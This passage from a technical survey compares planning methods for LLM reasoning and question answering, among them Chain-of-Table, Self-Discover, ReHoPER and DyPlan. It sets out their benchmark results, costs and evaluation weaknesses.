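| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 74.5 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 52.3 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.3 | 72.8 | 71.4 | 63.9 | 77.1 |

In the retest, PEARL no longer beat a direct answer by more than a fraction of a point, and it did worse than chain of thought with every model. These averages overstate PEARL's performance because they cover only questions that every method completed. On QuALITY, its plans failed to run for 27% of questions with GPT-4o-mini, 39% with Llama and 17% with Qwen. The smaller models may be worse than GPT-4 at writing valid plans, so the retest does not show that PEARL would fail with a stronger model.

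Some plans ran but made a false assumption about the document. When asked about a murder, GPT-4o-mini followed its PEARL plan and invented a motive without support in the document. A planner that has not read the document can easily make this mistake, because an instruction to find the motive assumes that the document gives one.

PPA-Plan tries to prevent such errors by having the model first list up to three assumptions that the plan should avoid. For "How many times has Critten been a Nilly?", one is that the text states the total. The plan should instead collect every occasion and count them. The model writes these warnings from the question alone, so they can be wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 300 of them, it found 32% unsupported by the text and 22% harmful to the reasoning.

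PPA-Plan beat chain of thought with Llama and Qwen, but not with GPT-4o-mini. Here too, leaving out failed plans raises the reported accuracy. With Qwen on LongReason, PPA-Plan scored 72.3% on the questions that every method completed and 59.8% on the full set. On 200 LongReason questions answered by Qwen, it led PEARL by six points when Claude matched answers to options, but the two systems tied when GPT-4o did the matching with a revised prompt.

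### Chain-of-Table's loop

For Chain-of-Table, Wang and colleagues gave the model five operations: add a column, select rows, select columns, group the rows by a column and count them, and sort the rows. Each round has three steps:

1. The model receives the question, the current table and the operations so far, and picks the next operation.
2. A second prompt asks for the arguments, such as which rows to keep or what values to put in a new column.
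3. A program applies the operation and returns the changed table.

The rounds continue until the model chooses to stop. It then receives the last table with the question and writes the answer. In the first step, the model writes a complete plan, but the program keeps only the name of the next operation because the rest of the plan refers to a table that is about to change.

Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the operations, T₀ the original table and T₁, T₂ and so on the tables that result. Leaving aside the choice of arguments, the probability of a plan z with three operations is

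P(f₁ | q, T₀) · P(f₂ | q, T₁, f₁) · P(f₃ | q, T₂, f₁, f₂)

PEARL can choose the second or third action based on the question and the earlier lines of the plan, but never based on the results of running those lines.

One of the paper's examples is a table of the first ten finishers in a cycle race. The question is which country had the most cyclists in the top ten. No column gives the country, which appears only after each name, as in "Alejandro Valverde (ESP)". The model therefore adds a country column. From first place to tenth, its values are ESP, RUS, ITA, ITA, ITA, RUS, ESP, FRA, ESP and FRA. The next operations keep all ten rows, drop the columns that are no longer needed and group the rows by country. The program returns these counts:

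| Country | Cyclists |
|---|---|
| ITA | 3 |
| ESP | 3 |
| RUS | 2 |
| FRA | 2 |

The answer in the example is Italy, although Italy and Spain are tied in the counts. So a correct final table can still lead to an incomplete answer.

### What Chain-of-Table gained

The main tests were WikiTQ, which has 4,344 test questions about Wikipedia tables, and TabFact, where the task is to judge whether a statement about a table is true. Gao, Chen and Sun (2025) later repeated both tests with newer models in *Utilizing Training Data to Improve LLM Reasoning for Tabular Understanding*. The first three rows of the table come from the original experiments and the last three from the repetition. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

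| Model | WikiTQ, chain of thought | WikiTQ, Chain-of-Table | TabFact, chain of thought | TabFact, Chain-of-Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 60.4 | 67.3 | 79.1 | 86.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.5 | 59.9 | 65.4 | 80.2 |
| LLaMA 2 | 36.1 | 42.6 | 60.5 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.2 | 65.3 | 75.8 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.3 | 70.8 | 75.2 | 85.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 70.4 | 83.9 | 86.2 |

Chain-of-Table has held up better than PEARL. It still beat chain of thought with every model, but its gain on WikiTQ shrank from 6–7 points to 1–5 points. Chain of thought improves when the model can run code. With GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought with code execution reached 67.3% on WikiTQ, two points above Chain-of-Table.

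Part of the original gain comes from having a program do the counting exactly. When Wang and colleagues removed the operation that groups and counts rows, PaLM 2's accuracy on WikiTQ fell from 67.3% to 61.9%, close to the 60.4% it reached with chain of thought. Planning still matters because the model has to recognise when a question calls for counting.

Results for the same system also vary widely between studies. Chain-of-Table with GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% on WikiTQ in experiments by Gao and colleagues, 67.5% in *Table-Critic* (Yu, Chen and Wang, 2025) and 55.6% in *PoTable* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024). This 12-point spread is larger than any of the WikiTQ gains in the table, so small differences between methods mean little unless the same researchers tested both.

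None of these retests of PEARL and Chain-of-Table used a reasoning model (a model trained to write long reasoning before it answers), so they don't show whether operation plans add anything to what such a model already does.

### Fixing the plan or revising it

A plan written in advance needs fewer calls to the model. PEARL's plans average four actions, so a typical question takes one call to plan and up to four to carry out the actions, plus any corrections. Chain-of-Table needs at least two calls for each operation and one for the answer, so four operations take at least nine. The number can reach 25, because the model generates eight candidate answers whenever it selects rows or columns. But the calls differ in how much computation they take, because each of PEARL's actions requires the model to read the whole document again, while a table may get shorter with each operation.

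More model calls did not clearly make answers more accurate. Mao and colleagues compared several methods on TabFact with GPT-4o-mini. Writing one plan in advance and then Python code for each step took at most 6 calls and scored 85.9%. Chain-of-Table took up to 22 calls and scored 85.2%. Planning in stages, with separate plans for selecting rows, cleaning the data and reasoning, took at most 10 calls and scored highest, at 88.9%. This suggests that a few well-placed chances to replan may be enough. But the comparison is imperfect because Python allows many more operations than the five in Chain-of-Table.

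In experiments on documents by Kim and colleagues, ReAct, which replans after every action, scored 7 to 16 points below PEARL, although both used the same actions. The three models tested are fairly small and may have had trouble managing long series of actions, so a stronger model might benefit more from replanning.

Errors also spread differently in the two systems. A mistaken result in PEARL goes into the later prompts that use it, but those prompts also contain the full document, so GPT-4 may detect the conflict. However, it cannot change the plan. If the plan compares only the beginning and end of a passage, GPT-4 cannot add a step based on what it reads in the middle.

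Chain-of-Table can change its plan after seeing the result of each operation, but this helps only when the result looks wrong. By then, the table may no longer contain the information needed to find the mistake. Suppose that in the cycling example the model had entered FRA for the Spanish rider in ninth place. The counts would then be three each for Italy and France and two each for Spain and Russia. Those counts would not look wrong, and once a later operation had dropped the column of names, the model could not use the table to correct the error.

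Dropping data too early can lower accuracy. When Mao and colleagues added a stage that removes columns that seem irrelevant, accuracy on simpler WikiTQ questions fell from 69.0% to 66.2%, which they attribute to the loss of useful context. In the original Chain-of-Table experiments, by contrast, PaLM 2 scored 4 points lower on TabFact when it could not select columns. The older model may have gained more from a smaller table than it lost from the missing information.

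To stop errors from spreading, Yu and colleagues had a model look for the first wrong step in a Chain-of-Table solution, explain the mistake and redo the solution from that step, without seeing the faulty steps that followed. With Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on WikiTQ rose from 68.3% to 77.2%. The revisions corrected wrong answers on 9.6% of all questions and made right answers wrong on 0.7%. The process took about twice as much computation as Chain-of-Table alone.

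Repeated attempts helped far less. A majority vote over 15 Chain-of-Table solutions reached only 70.0%, which suggests that the model tends to make the same mistakes each time. An earlier self-criticism method also gained little on the same solutions, correcting 5.6% of answers but introducing errors in 4.9%.

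## One plan per task, per question or per step

PEARL writes a plan for every question, and Chain-of-Table makes a new choice after every operation. Planning once for a whole type of question and reusing the plan takes fewer model calls, but the plan may not suit some questions. The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from experiments with the Self-Discover method.

### One plan for a whole task

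Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-DISCOVER*, had a model build its plan from 39 pieces of general advice, which they call reasoning modules. One is simply "Let's think step by step", while others ask how to simplify the problem or what assumptions lie behind it. The model sees a few questions from the task, without their answers, and goes through three steps:

1. Select: it picks the modules that look useful.
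2. Adapt: it rewrites them for the task. Advice to break a problem into parts might become an instruction to calculate each arithmetic operation in order.
3. Implement: it turns the adapted modules into a list of labelled blanks, with a human-written list for another task as a guide.

The model plans its reasoning steps once per task, as a list with blanks to fill in. For each question, it receives the same list and fills in the blanks, ending with the answer. This method uses only prompting, whereas some other systems train a model to choose among strategies.

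In one task, the model must name a shape from its drawing commands. With either chain of thought or Plan-and-Solve, the model wrongly decided that the lines did not form a closed path and answered "kite". The Self-Discover plan had blanks for the start and end of each line and for whether the path closed. The model filled them in, found seven points on a closed path and correctly answered "heptagon".

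The researchers used three benchmarks. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks that were difficult for earlier models. In T4D, the model reads a short story and must decide what to do by working out what the characters know. MATH consists of competition problems, and the researchers used 200 of them. The table gives the accuracy of two models from 2023, in per cent.

| Model and method | BIG-Bench Hard | T4D | MATH |
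|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, chain of thought | 60 | 40 | 42 |
| PaLM 2, Plan-and-Solve | 61 | 42 | 49 |
| PaLM 2, Self-Discover | 67 | 69 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 75 | 52 | 71 |
| GPT-4, Plan-and-Solve | 73 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-4, Self-Discover | 81 | 85 | 73 |

The gains were largest on T4D and smallest on MATH, where the researchers had the model write a new plan for each problem because they had already decided that the problems were too complex to share one. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 61% to 90% on questions about sports, but chain of thought did better on six of the 23 tasks, and most of those six require exact calculation or tracking. On multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 92% to 70%.

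People checked whether they could reach the right answers to the 200 MATH problems by following PaLM 2's plans, and they could for 175. The 25 bad plans accounted for about a quarter of the 99 wrong answers, and the rest came from mistakes in carrying out a sound plan. One bad plan was for counting the numbers up to 2005 that are multiples of 3 or 4 but not of 12. It added the 668 multiples of 3 to the 501 multiples of 4 and subtracted the 167 multiples of 12 once, which gives 1,002. The multiples of 12 are in both groups, so the plan should have subtracted them twice, which gives 835.

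Zhou and colleagues also claim, from a test of GPT-4 on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, that Self-Discover needs 10 to 40 times less computation than methods that sample repeatedly. Self-Discover needed one call per question, plus three per task for planning. A majority vote over ten chains of thought needed ten calls per question, and a vote over answers produced with each module separately needed 40. Self-Discover was more accurate than either. But these figures are numbers of calls, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Self-Discover's prompts and answers are longer than those for chain of thought, so the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in calls.

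### A new plan for each question

Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025), in *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, had the model repeat the planning steps for every question. That takes four calls per question, three to plan and one to answer. A task with 200 questions needs 800 calls, compared with 203 when all the questions share one plan.

They also compared two forms of plan. A structured plan, as in the original Self-Discover, is a set of labelled blanks in JSON, a format that programs can read. An unstructured plan describes the steps in ordinary language, and the model writes its reasoning freely. For the shape question, a structured plan might have a blank labelled "path closed?", while an unstructured one might be "trace the lines and see whether they return to the start".

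The table gives accuracy in per cent for LLaMA 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. The model wrote each shared plan after seeing ten questions from the task. It wrote each per-question plan after seeing only that question, except in the last two rows, where it also saw five others.

| Plan | BIG-Bench Hard, LLaMA | BIG-Bench Hard, Mistral | T4D, LLaMA | T4D, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, structured | 86.6 | 82.0 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
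| Per question, structured | 85.1 | 83.1 | 73.2 | 76.1 |
| Per question, unstructured | 87.3 | 85.6 | 78.9 | 82.1 |
| Per question, structured, five examples | 85.1 | 84.2 | 71.1 | 78.9 |
| Per question, unstructured, five examples | 87.0 | 86.3 | 86.4 | 88.3 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, unstructured per-question plans without examples beat the shared plans by 3.5 percentage points with Mistral (4.30% in relative terms) and 0.7 points with LLaMA (0.79%). On T4D, LLaMA's shared plan beat its structured per-question plans by 27 points (36.56%) and its unstructured ones by 21 points (26.74%).

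On BIG-Bench Hard, writing plans in ordinary language helped more than planning separately for each question. With structured plans, replacing a shared plan with one per question raised Mistral's accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered LLaMA's by 1.5. Switching the per-question plans to ordinary language then added 2.4 points for Mistral and 2.2 for LLaMA. On MATH, where all the plans were per question, the same switch raised LLaMA from 63.5% to 75.5% and Mistral from 67.5% to 76.5%. Gunasekara and Ratnayake did not test a shared plan in ordinary language, which might have done best on BIG-Bench Hard.

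BIG-Bench Hard is also less varied than it looks in this comparison, because each of its tasks (27 in the version tested) had its own shared plan. About two-thirds of Mistral's net gain came from three tasks, two on tracking shuffled objects and one on shapes. On the task with five shuffled objects, its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 98.4%. Questions within each of these tasks need much the same steps, so the shared plan was probably poor for the whole task.

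### When a shared plan is good enough

A simple model shows what planning per question has to achieve. Suppose that a system answers correctly with probability u when its plan suits the question and with a lower probability v when it doesn't. Let s be the share of questions that the shared plan suits, and p the probability that a newly written plan suits its question. Then

accuracy with per-question plans − accuracy with a shared plan = (p − s)(u − v)

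Planning per question is therefore more accurate only when p is greater than s. With u = 0.9, v = 0.5 and p = 0.8, per-question plans give an accuracy of 82%. A shared plan that suits every question gives 90%, but one that suits half of them gives 70%.

T4D is close to the first case. Its stories come from templates in which people enter, leave and move objects, so one good plan can suit nearly all of them. Writing a new plan for each story improves the fit only a little and adds many more chances for error. Seeing several stories also helps the model recognise the pattern. Showing it five others before it planned raised accuracy with unstructured plans by 7.5 points for LLaMA and 6.2 for Mistral, but this was still 14 and 8 points below accuracy with the shared plans.

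A poor shared plan can lower performance on every question in the task, as probably happened with Mistral on the shuffled objects, whereas errors in per-question plans tend to average out over a test. However, someone can try a shared plan on a few questions with known answers and replace it if it does badly, which is impossible for a plan that the system will use only once.

### Stored patterns combined for each question

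A middle course is to store small pieces of plans, test them in advance and let the model combine them for each question. Jeong, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *When Thoughts Meet Facts*, call these pieces thought templates. A model used 50 training questions with known answers to write 172 templates for MuSiQue, the multi-hop dataset designed to block guessing. Each template has a name, a description, a few steps and an example. One is for finding who created a work, and another is for finding where someone was born or died.

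At test time, the prompt contains all the templates, the question and a large set of documents. The model chooses which templates to use and in what order, and answers in the same call.

The researchers revised the templates before the test. They scored each template by the quality of the model's answers on the training questions where it had used that template. A second model examined the failures of low-scoring templates, explained what was wrong and recommended keeping, fixing or discarding the template, or adding a new one. For example, a template for finding neighbouring territories ended with a vague instruction to choose one "based on context". The revised version uses the place found in the previous step and checks each neighbour against the conditions in the question. On a test question about a city near a footballer's birthplace, the model answered "Oconto Falls" with the old template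 and "Green Bay", the correct answer, with the new one.

The table gives F1 on MuSiQue for three models that had all the documents in the prompt.

| Model | Documents only | Documents and step-by-step instruction | Documents and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.9 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.5 | 67.2 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 66.4 |

Claude's F1 was 70.5 before any revision, which accounts for most of its improvement. Two rounds of revision raised it to 73.3, but a third lowered it to 71.1. F1 was 67.8 when each template covered a whole solution instead of a reusable part, so being able to recombine the parts matters. The templates also contain examples from the training questions, which the baselines as described did not have, so some of the gain may come from the examples rather than the plans.

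Templates work only for questions like those that produced them. On CRAG, another multi-hop dataset, Claude scored 30.1 with templates made for CRAG, 21.7 with templates from a dataset of Wikipedia questions and 18.3 with templates from a dataset on housing law. It scored 18.9 with just the documents and the step-by-step instruction. In the simple model, the templates raise p only on familiar kinds of question. They also made the average prompt about a third longer.

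Higher F1 did not always mean greater faithfulness to the source. One question asks why Roncalli, the future Pope John XXIII, left the place where the creator of *Crucifixion* died. Without templates, Claude identified the artist as Titian and found that Roncalli had left Venice for the conclave in Rome, but declined to answer because it could not find Titian's place of death in the documents. With templates, it cited the same two documents and gave the reference answer, that Roncalli left for the conclave. It probably supplied Titian's place of death from memory. Jeong and colleagues present this as a success, and the answer is true, but a template that calls for a place of death could also lead a model to invent one.

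### Planning again at every step

Each of these systems settles on a plan before the model learns anything from carrying it out. *ReHoPER* (Ahmadnia and Caragea, 2026) instead uses receding-horizon planning, an idea from control engineering in which the model plans several steps ahead, takes only the first and then plans again. The planning horizon is the list of intermediate questions the model currently expects to ask, and the model decides how long the list is.

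ReHoPER first has the model answer the original question directly. It then starts six separate attempts, or rollouts, each of which repeats these steps:

1. The model lists the intermediate questions that it expects to need.
2. A program picks the first one that this rollout has not already asked and discards the rest.
3. The model answers it, and the program adds the question and answer to the rollout's history.
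4. The model uses the history to answer the original question again.

A rollout stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the list contains nothing new. The final answer is the most common answer to the original question, out of at most 1 + 6 × 10 = 61.

One question in the MoreHopQA dataset asks for the computer code of the last letter of the first name of the drummer in the band that recorded "What Lovers Do". A rollout might start by asking which band recorded the song. Once the answer is Maroon 5, the next list can use the band's name when asking for its drummer. The drummer is Matt Flynn, whose first name ends in t, and the code for t is 116.

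The next table compares ReHoPER with simpler methods on MoreHopQA, murder mysteries from the MuSR dataset, and a task of joining the second-to-last letters of four words. The figures are average accuracies in per cent for seven models. Every method except Self-Discover used the Plan-and-Solve prompt to answer the original question. "Vote only" takes a majority vote over 61 direct answers. In "fixed list", each rollout keeps its first list of questions, and in "no horizon", the model proposes just one question at a time.

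| Test | Per-question Self-Discover | Vote only | Fixed list | No horizon | ReHoPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoreHopQA | 47.4 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 73.4 |
| Murder mysteries | 63.2 | 68.5 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| Second-to-last letters | 13.2 | 31.7 | 45.0 | 48.6 | 54.5 |

On MoreHopQA, intermediate questions helped only when the model could revise them, and even then the gain over voting was about two points. The test has only 150 questions, so this gain is about three questions per model. On the murder mysteries, asking intermediate questions helped, but replanning added almost nothing. On the letter task, both helped a lot.

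Self-Discover's low scores are weak evidence against planning per question, because it appears to have produced only one answer per question, while the other methods used a vote over many answers. The adapted prompt may also have caused formatting errors. On the simpler task of joining the last letters of words, Qwen3 with long reasoning switched on scored 97.2% with voting alone and 1.2% with Self-Discover.

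Replanning may help by making rollouts longer rather than by changing their direction. On MoreHopQA, rollouts averaged three questions with a fixed list and seven in ReHoPER, so the fixed-list rollouts also contributed fewer votes. On the letter task, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 40.8% with a fixed list and 61.2% with replanning. But replanning changed its third, fourth and fifth questions in at most 8% of cases, so much of the improvement may come from continuing for longer.

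The check for repeated questions also doesn't always prevent a rollout from stalling. In one failed attempt at the letter task, the model generated four differently worded questions about the lengths of the words, and the program accepted each one as new. The attempt used all ten rounds and got two letters wrong.

Voting helps because individual rollouts are unreliable. Across the models, prompts and three tests in the analysis, the last answer from a single rollout was right 55.5% of the time on average. A vote over the last answers from all six rollouts was right 62.2% of the time, and a vote that also included the earlier answers was right 64.6% of the time. Different plans can therefore be useful when the system combines their answers, but a system that follows only one plan per question has no answers from other plans to outvote a wrong one.

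This protection requires many more model calls. Each round takes three, so ReHoPER needs up to 181 calls per question, and about 130 on a typical MoreHopQA question, compared with 61 for voting alone. Ahmadnia and Caragea gave the voting baseline 181 samples on the letter tasks and found that the extra samples hardly helped. With Phi-4 on second-to-last letters, for example, accuracy was 11.1% with 61 samples, 10.8% with 181 and 59.3% with ReHoPER. They did not report this comparison for MoreHopQA, where ReHoPER's gain is smaller and might be easier to match with more samples.

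The benefit was also small or absent for models that already reason at length. Without any added instruction to reason or plan, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 52.9% over eight tests with voting and 71.1% with ReHoPER. Qwen3, with long reasoning switched on, rose only from 79.1% to 80.2%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 78.9% to 77.9%. On MoreHopQA alone, Qwen3 gained almost five points and gpt-oss-20b lost two.

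## Choosing for each question whether to answer, reason, decompose or retrieve

A per-question plan can be as short as one word. In DyPlan, a system from Meta and the University of California, Los Angeles, the model reads the question and outputs the name of one of four strategies: answer directly, write a chain of thought, split the question into smaller ones in the style of Self-Ask, or retrieve passages from Wikipedia and reason from them. Parekh, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Strategy Planning for Efficient Question Answering with Large Language Models*, wanted this choice to save computation as well as raise accuracy. The model follows one strategy at a time, whereas some other systems combine several actions in sequence.

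### When extra reasoning makes the answer worse

Retrieval with reasoning sometimes does worse than a direct answer, so choosing between them for each question can improve accuracy as well as save money. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which band had more members, Letters to Cleo or Screaming Trees. When Llama 3 8B gave only an answer, it correctly wrote "Letters to Cleo". When it reasoned step by step, it listed four members for each band, with mostly invented names for Letters to Cleo, and concluded that the bands were the same size.

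Retrieved passages can also fail to help. Asked whether Lo Hsiao-Ting or Basil Hoffman is younger, a model given passages wrote that Lo was born in 1985 and Hoffman in 1938, and that Hoffman was older, but then answered "Basil Hoffman". Answering directly, without retrieval, gave the correct answer, Lo Hsiao-Ting.

A model that guesses between two names is right half the time, so neither example proves that the model knew the answer. But weaker strategies often succeed where stronger ones fail. Parekh and colleagues ranked the strategies from weakest to strongest as direct answer, decomposition, chain of thought and retrieval, and added up the F1 from questions where this happened. The total was about 23.5 points on HotpotQA, 37 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 9 on MuSiQue.

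### Labels from the model's own successes

To train a model to choose, the researchers needed questions labelled with the right strategy. They ran the base model on every training question with all four strategies and labelled each question with the first strategy, in the order above, that gave the correct answer. If all four failed, they labelled the question "retrieval". Here is the rule applied to three questions, with invented results.

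| Question | Direct | Decompose | Chain of thought | Retrieve | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is older, the University of Oslo or Uppsala University? | right | right | wrong | right | Direct |
| In which country was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born? | wrong | wrong | right | right | Chain of thought |
| Who taught the composer of a certain forgotten opera? | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | Retrieve |

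Retrieval also works for the second question, but chain of thought comes earlier in the order. The third label is only a default, since retrieval failed too. A model that knew more about architects might answer the second question directly, which would change its label. This is why the researchers used the model's own answers rather than a larger model's.

The rule favours strategies near the front of the order over more reliable ones. Suppose that for some type of question a direct answer is right 60% of the time and retrieval 80%. Then 60% of those questions get the label "direct". A model that learns to give the most common label will answer all of them directly and get 60% right, although using retrieval for all of them would get 80% right.

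Lucky guesses make this worse. If the model can reliably answer 20% of two-option questions and picks at random on the rest, it gets another 40% right by chance, so two-thirds of its "direct" labels come from lucky guesses.

### Deciding, answering and checking

DyPlan works as a short conversation between a program and the model:

1. Decision: the program presents the question with a description of each strategy, and the model names one.
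2. Execution: the program tells the model to use that strategy, adding three Wikipedia passages if the choice was retrieval, and the model answers.
3. Verification: the model writes "yes" or "no" to indicate whether its answer is correct. After a "no", it returns to the first step and picks another strategy.

The basic version stops after the second step. DyPlan-verify, which includes all three steps, allows two rounds. In the earlier notation, the plan z is the name of a strategy, and its probability in the first round is P(z | q) because the model chooses before retrieving any passages. The model can learn that retrieval tends to help with a certain kind of question, but it can't predict whether the search will find anything useful for a particular one.

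The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for each step. They used the labels to train it to choose a strategy, and its own successful outputs to train it to carry out each one. For verification, they trained it on both right and wrong answers. To prepare it for a second round, they inserted a failed strategy and trained the model only on what should follow, so that it would not learn to repeat the bad first choice.

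For a fair comparison, they also fine-tuned a separate baseline for each strategy on the base model's successful outputs.

### Results on three multi-hop datasets

The table gives F1 on 1,000 questions from each dataset. Every system uses fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. The separate classifier is a smaller model that picks a strategy, and the majority vote combines the answers from all four strategies.

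| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 34.3 | 38.4 | 9.0 |
| Always decompose | 36.0 | 34.7 | 15.0 |
| Always chain of thought | 37.9 | 35.6 | 16.4 |
| Always retrieve | 48.6 | 40.0 | 18.4 |
| Separate classifier | 43.9 | 43.1 | 17.5 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 42.8 | 18.1 |
| DyPlan | 47.6 | 46.0 | 19.8 |
| DyPlan-verify | 48.5 | 49.6 | 20.4 |

Most of DyPlan's improvement over always retrieving comes from 2WikiMultihopQA, where it gained 6.0 points. It gained 1.4 points on MuSiQue and lost 1.0 on HotpotQA. Without 2WikiMultihopQA, DyPlan's average gain would fall from 2.1 points to 0.2, and DyPlan-verify's would fall from 3.8 to about 1.

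The potential gain from choosing a strategy for each question varies by dataset. On HotpotQA, retrieval beats every other fixed strategy by more than 10 points, so a system that always retrieves uses a good strategy for most questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, answering directly comes within two points of retrieval and beats chain of thought. Lucky guesses may explain some of this result, since many of the dataset's questions ask for a choice between two people or two films.

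DyPlan's gain of 1.4 points on MuSiQue probably has little to do with choosing a strategy for each question. It retrieved passages for 98% of the questions, so the other 2% could explain the gain only if most of them went from wrong to right. Training on several strategies at once may have made the model better at using the passages.

The gain on 2WikiMultihopQA also depends on the model. With Mistral 7B, always retrieving scored 52.0, DyPlan 53.6 and DyPlan-verify 54.8, so DyPlan's advantage over always retrieving was 1.6 points instead of six.

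DyPlan's savings are more consistent. Averaged over the three datasets, it generated 32% fewer tokens and made 26% fewer retrievals than the system that always retrieves. DyPlan-verify generated 11% fewer tokens and made 19% fewer retrievals. The savings were again largest on 2WikiMultihopQA, with half as many tokens and retrieval on only 48% of questions. The token counts exclude what the model reads, such as the prompts for the extra turns.

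Extra attempts don't explain DyPlan's results, because the majority vote generated four to nine times as many tokens as DyPlan and scored no higher on any dataset. DRAGIN, a 2024 system that retrieves passages partway through an answer when the model becomes uncertain, did better than DyPlan on two datasets without fine-tuning. It scored 50.2 on HotpotQA and 22.0 on MuSiQue, but only 41.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA. It also generated about 10 to 17 times as many tokens as DyPlan and retrieved two or three times per question. A model that can wait until it becomes uncertain has better information for deciding whether to retrieve than one that must decide from the question alone, but it generates much more text.

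### How well the model chooses

Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B judged poorly which questions it could answer without retrieval. With the decision prompt alone, it chose retrieval for nearly every question in 2WikiMultihopQA and scored an F1 of 40.6, about the same as the 40.4 from prompting it to retrieve every time. Adding 16 examples of good choices to the prompt made its choices more varied but lowered F1 to 37.0. Fine-tuning raised F1 to 46.0. On the other two datasets, the decision prompt did worse than always retrieving, with or without the examples.

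For 61.7% of HotpotQA questions, the trained model chose the strategy that the labelling rule would assign. The separate classifier did so for 48.1%, and always choosing the most common strategy would have done so for 30.8%. A different choice can still lead to a correct answer, since retrieval may succeed on a question that the model could have answered directly.

An oracle that always chose the best strategy for each question would score 60.5 on HotpotQA, 12.0 points above DyPlan-verify. It would add 10.6 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 2.6 on MuSiQue. These figures overstate what a better planner could achieve, because the oracle chooses a strategy after seeing which ones succeeded. For example, four independent random guesses at a two-option question have a 94% chance (1 − (1/2)⁴) of including the right answer. The oracle's score would count all of these successes, even though no planner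 could predict which guess would be right.

The verification step has a similar limit. The model rejected 8% of its first answers on HotpotQA, 13% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 16% on MuSiQue, and 80%, 71% and 97% of the rejected answers were wrong. But judging by the basic version's exact-match scores, about 64%, 62% and 90% of all first answers would have been wrong, so the check caught only about 10% to 17% of the errors. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it was not much more precise than rejecting answers at random.

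### Fewer retrievals and the risk of hallucination

Parekh and colleagues warn that their method may increase hallucination because it encourages the model to retrieve less. They didn't measure hallucination, and F1 alone would not reveal it.

Their examples show how the problem could arise. One question asks where the father of Eugene Fubini was born. The system that always retrieves identified him as Guido Fubini, found no birthplace in the passages and answered "unknown". DyPlan chose chain of thought and correctly answered "Italy" from memory. In another case, DyPlan-verify first retrieved passages about the film *Lettre Ouverte* and answered that they did not specify the director. The verification step rejected this, and the model then answered directly that the director was born in Paris. The researchers count this as a successful correction, although it replaced an abstention with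 an unsupported answer.

A correct answer can also rest on a false fact. When asked whether the directors of *The Princess Bride* and *I Never Sang for My Father* came from the same country, the model first answered no. In the second round, its reasoning named the directors as Rob Reiner and John Erman, both American, and it answered yes. The second film's director was Gilbert Cates, who was also American. Exact match scores the answer as fully correct, but a reader who trusted the explanation would believe that Erman directed the film. These cases are too few to show how often such things happen.

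### A separate classifier

*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate classifier with 770 million parameters to choose how to handle each question. The classifier sorts questions into those that the answering model can handle from memory, those that need one retrieval, and those that need repeated retrieval with reasoning in between. The answering model needs no training, so the method also works with a commercial model that researchers can't fine-tune.

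The labels follow nearly the same rule as DyPlan's, where each question is labeled with the simplest method that succeeds. If every method fails, a question from a single-hop dataset is labeled for one retrieval, and a question from a multi-hop dataset for repeated retrieval.

The researchers tested the system on 500 questions from each of six datasets, three single-hop and three multi-hop. The table gives average F1 and the time per question, scaled so that the time with one retrieval is 1. FLAN-T5-XL is a Google model with 3 billion parameters.

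| Method | FLAN-T5-XL, F1 | FLAN-T5-XL, time | GPT-3.5, F1 | GPT-3.5, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 21.1 | 0.11 | 48.6 | 0.71 |
| One retrieval | 44.3 | 1.00 | 47.0 | 1.00 |
| Repeated retrieval | 48.9 | 8.81 | 50.9 | 3.33 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 46.9 | 3.60 | 50.9 | 1.46 |
| Oracle choice | 56.3 | 2.11 | 62.8 | 1.03 |

Adaptive-RAG is faster than the best fixed method but does not score higher. With GPT-3.5, it matched the score of repeated retrieval in less than half the time. With FLAN-T5-XL, it was also much faster but scored two points lower.

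The classifier may partly be learning which dataset a question comes from. Judging by the results for the individual datasets, FLAN-T5-XL would reach an average F1 of 49.4 by retrieving once for questions from single-hop datasets and repeatedly for questions from multi-hop ones. That is 2.4 points higher than choosing for each question, though it would take about a quarter more time. This rule can't be used in practice, because real users' questions don't come with a dataset name. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that choosing per question is more accurate than choosing per type of question.

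The classifier put 54.5% of questions in the right group. It recognised only 31% of those that the model could answer from memory, and sent most of the rest to a single retrieval. This mistake usually adds time more than it reduces accuracy, since one retrieval took about 3 seconds and an answer from memory took a third of a second. The classifier also sent 31% of multi-hop questions to a single retrieval, which is more likely to produce a wrong answer. A more accurate classifier can therefore lead to worse answers. When Jeong and colleagues trained one without the dataset-based labels, its accuracy rose to 60.3%, but the answers got worse.

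A classifier with 60 million parameters did almost as well as the large one, with an F1 of 45.8 against 46.9. Much of the useful signal must therefore be in the question's wording, which even a very small model can pick up. But a small model has no access to the answering model's memory. This may be why DyPlan, which uses one model to both choose and answer, beat a separate classifier on all three of its datasets. That classifier was built for the comparison and chose among four strategies, so the result does not directly test Adaptive-RAG.

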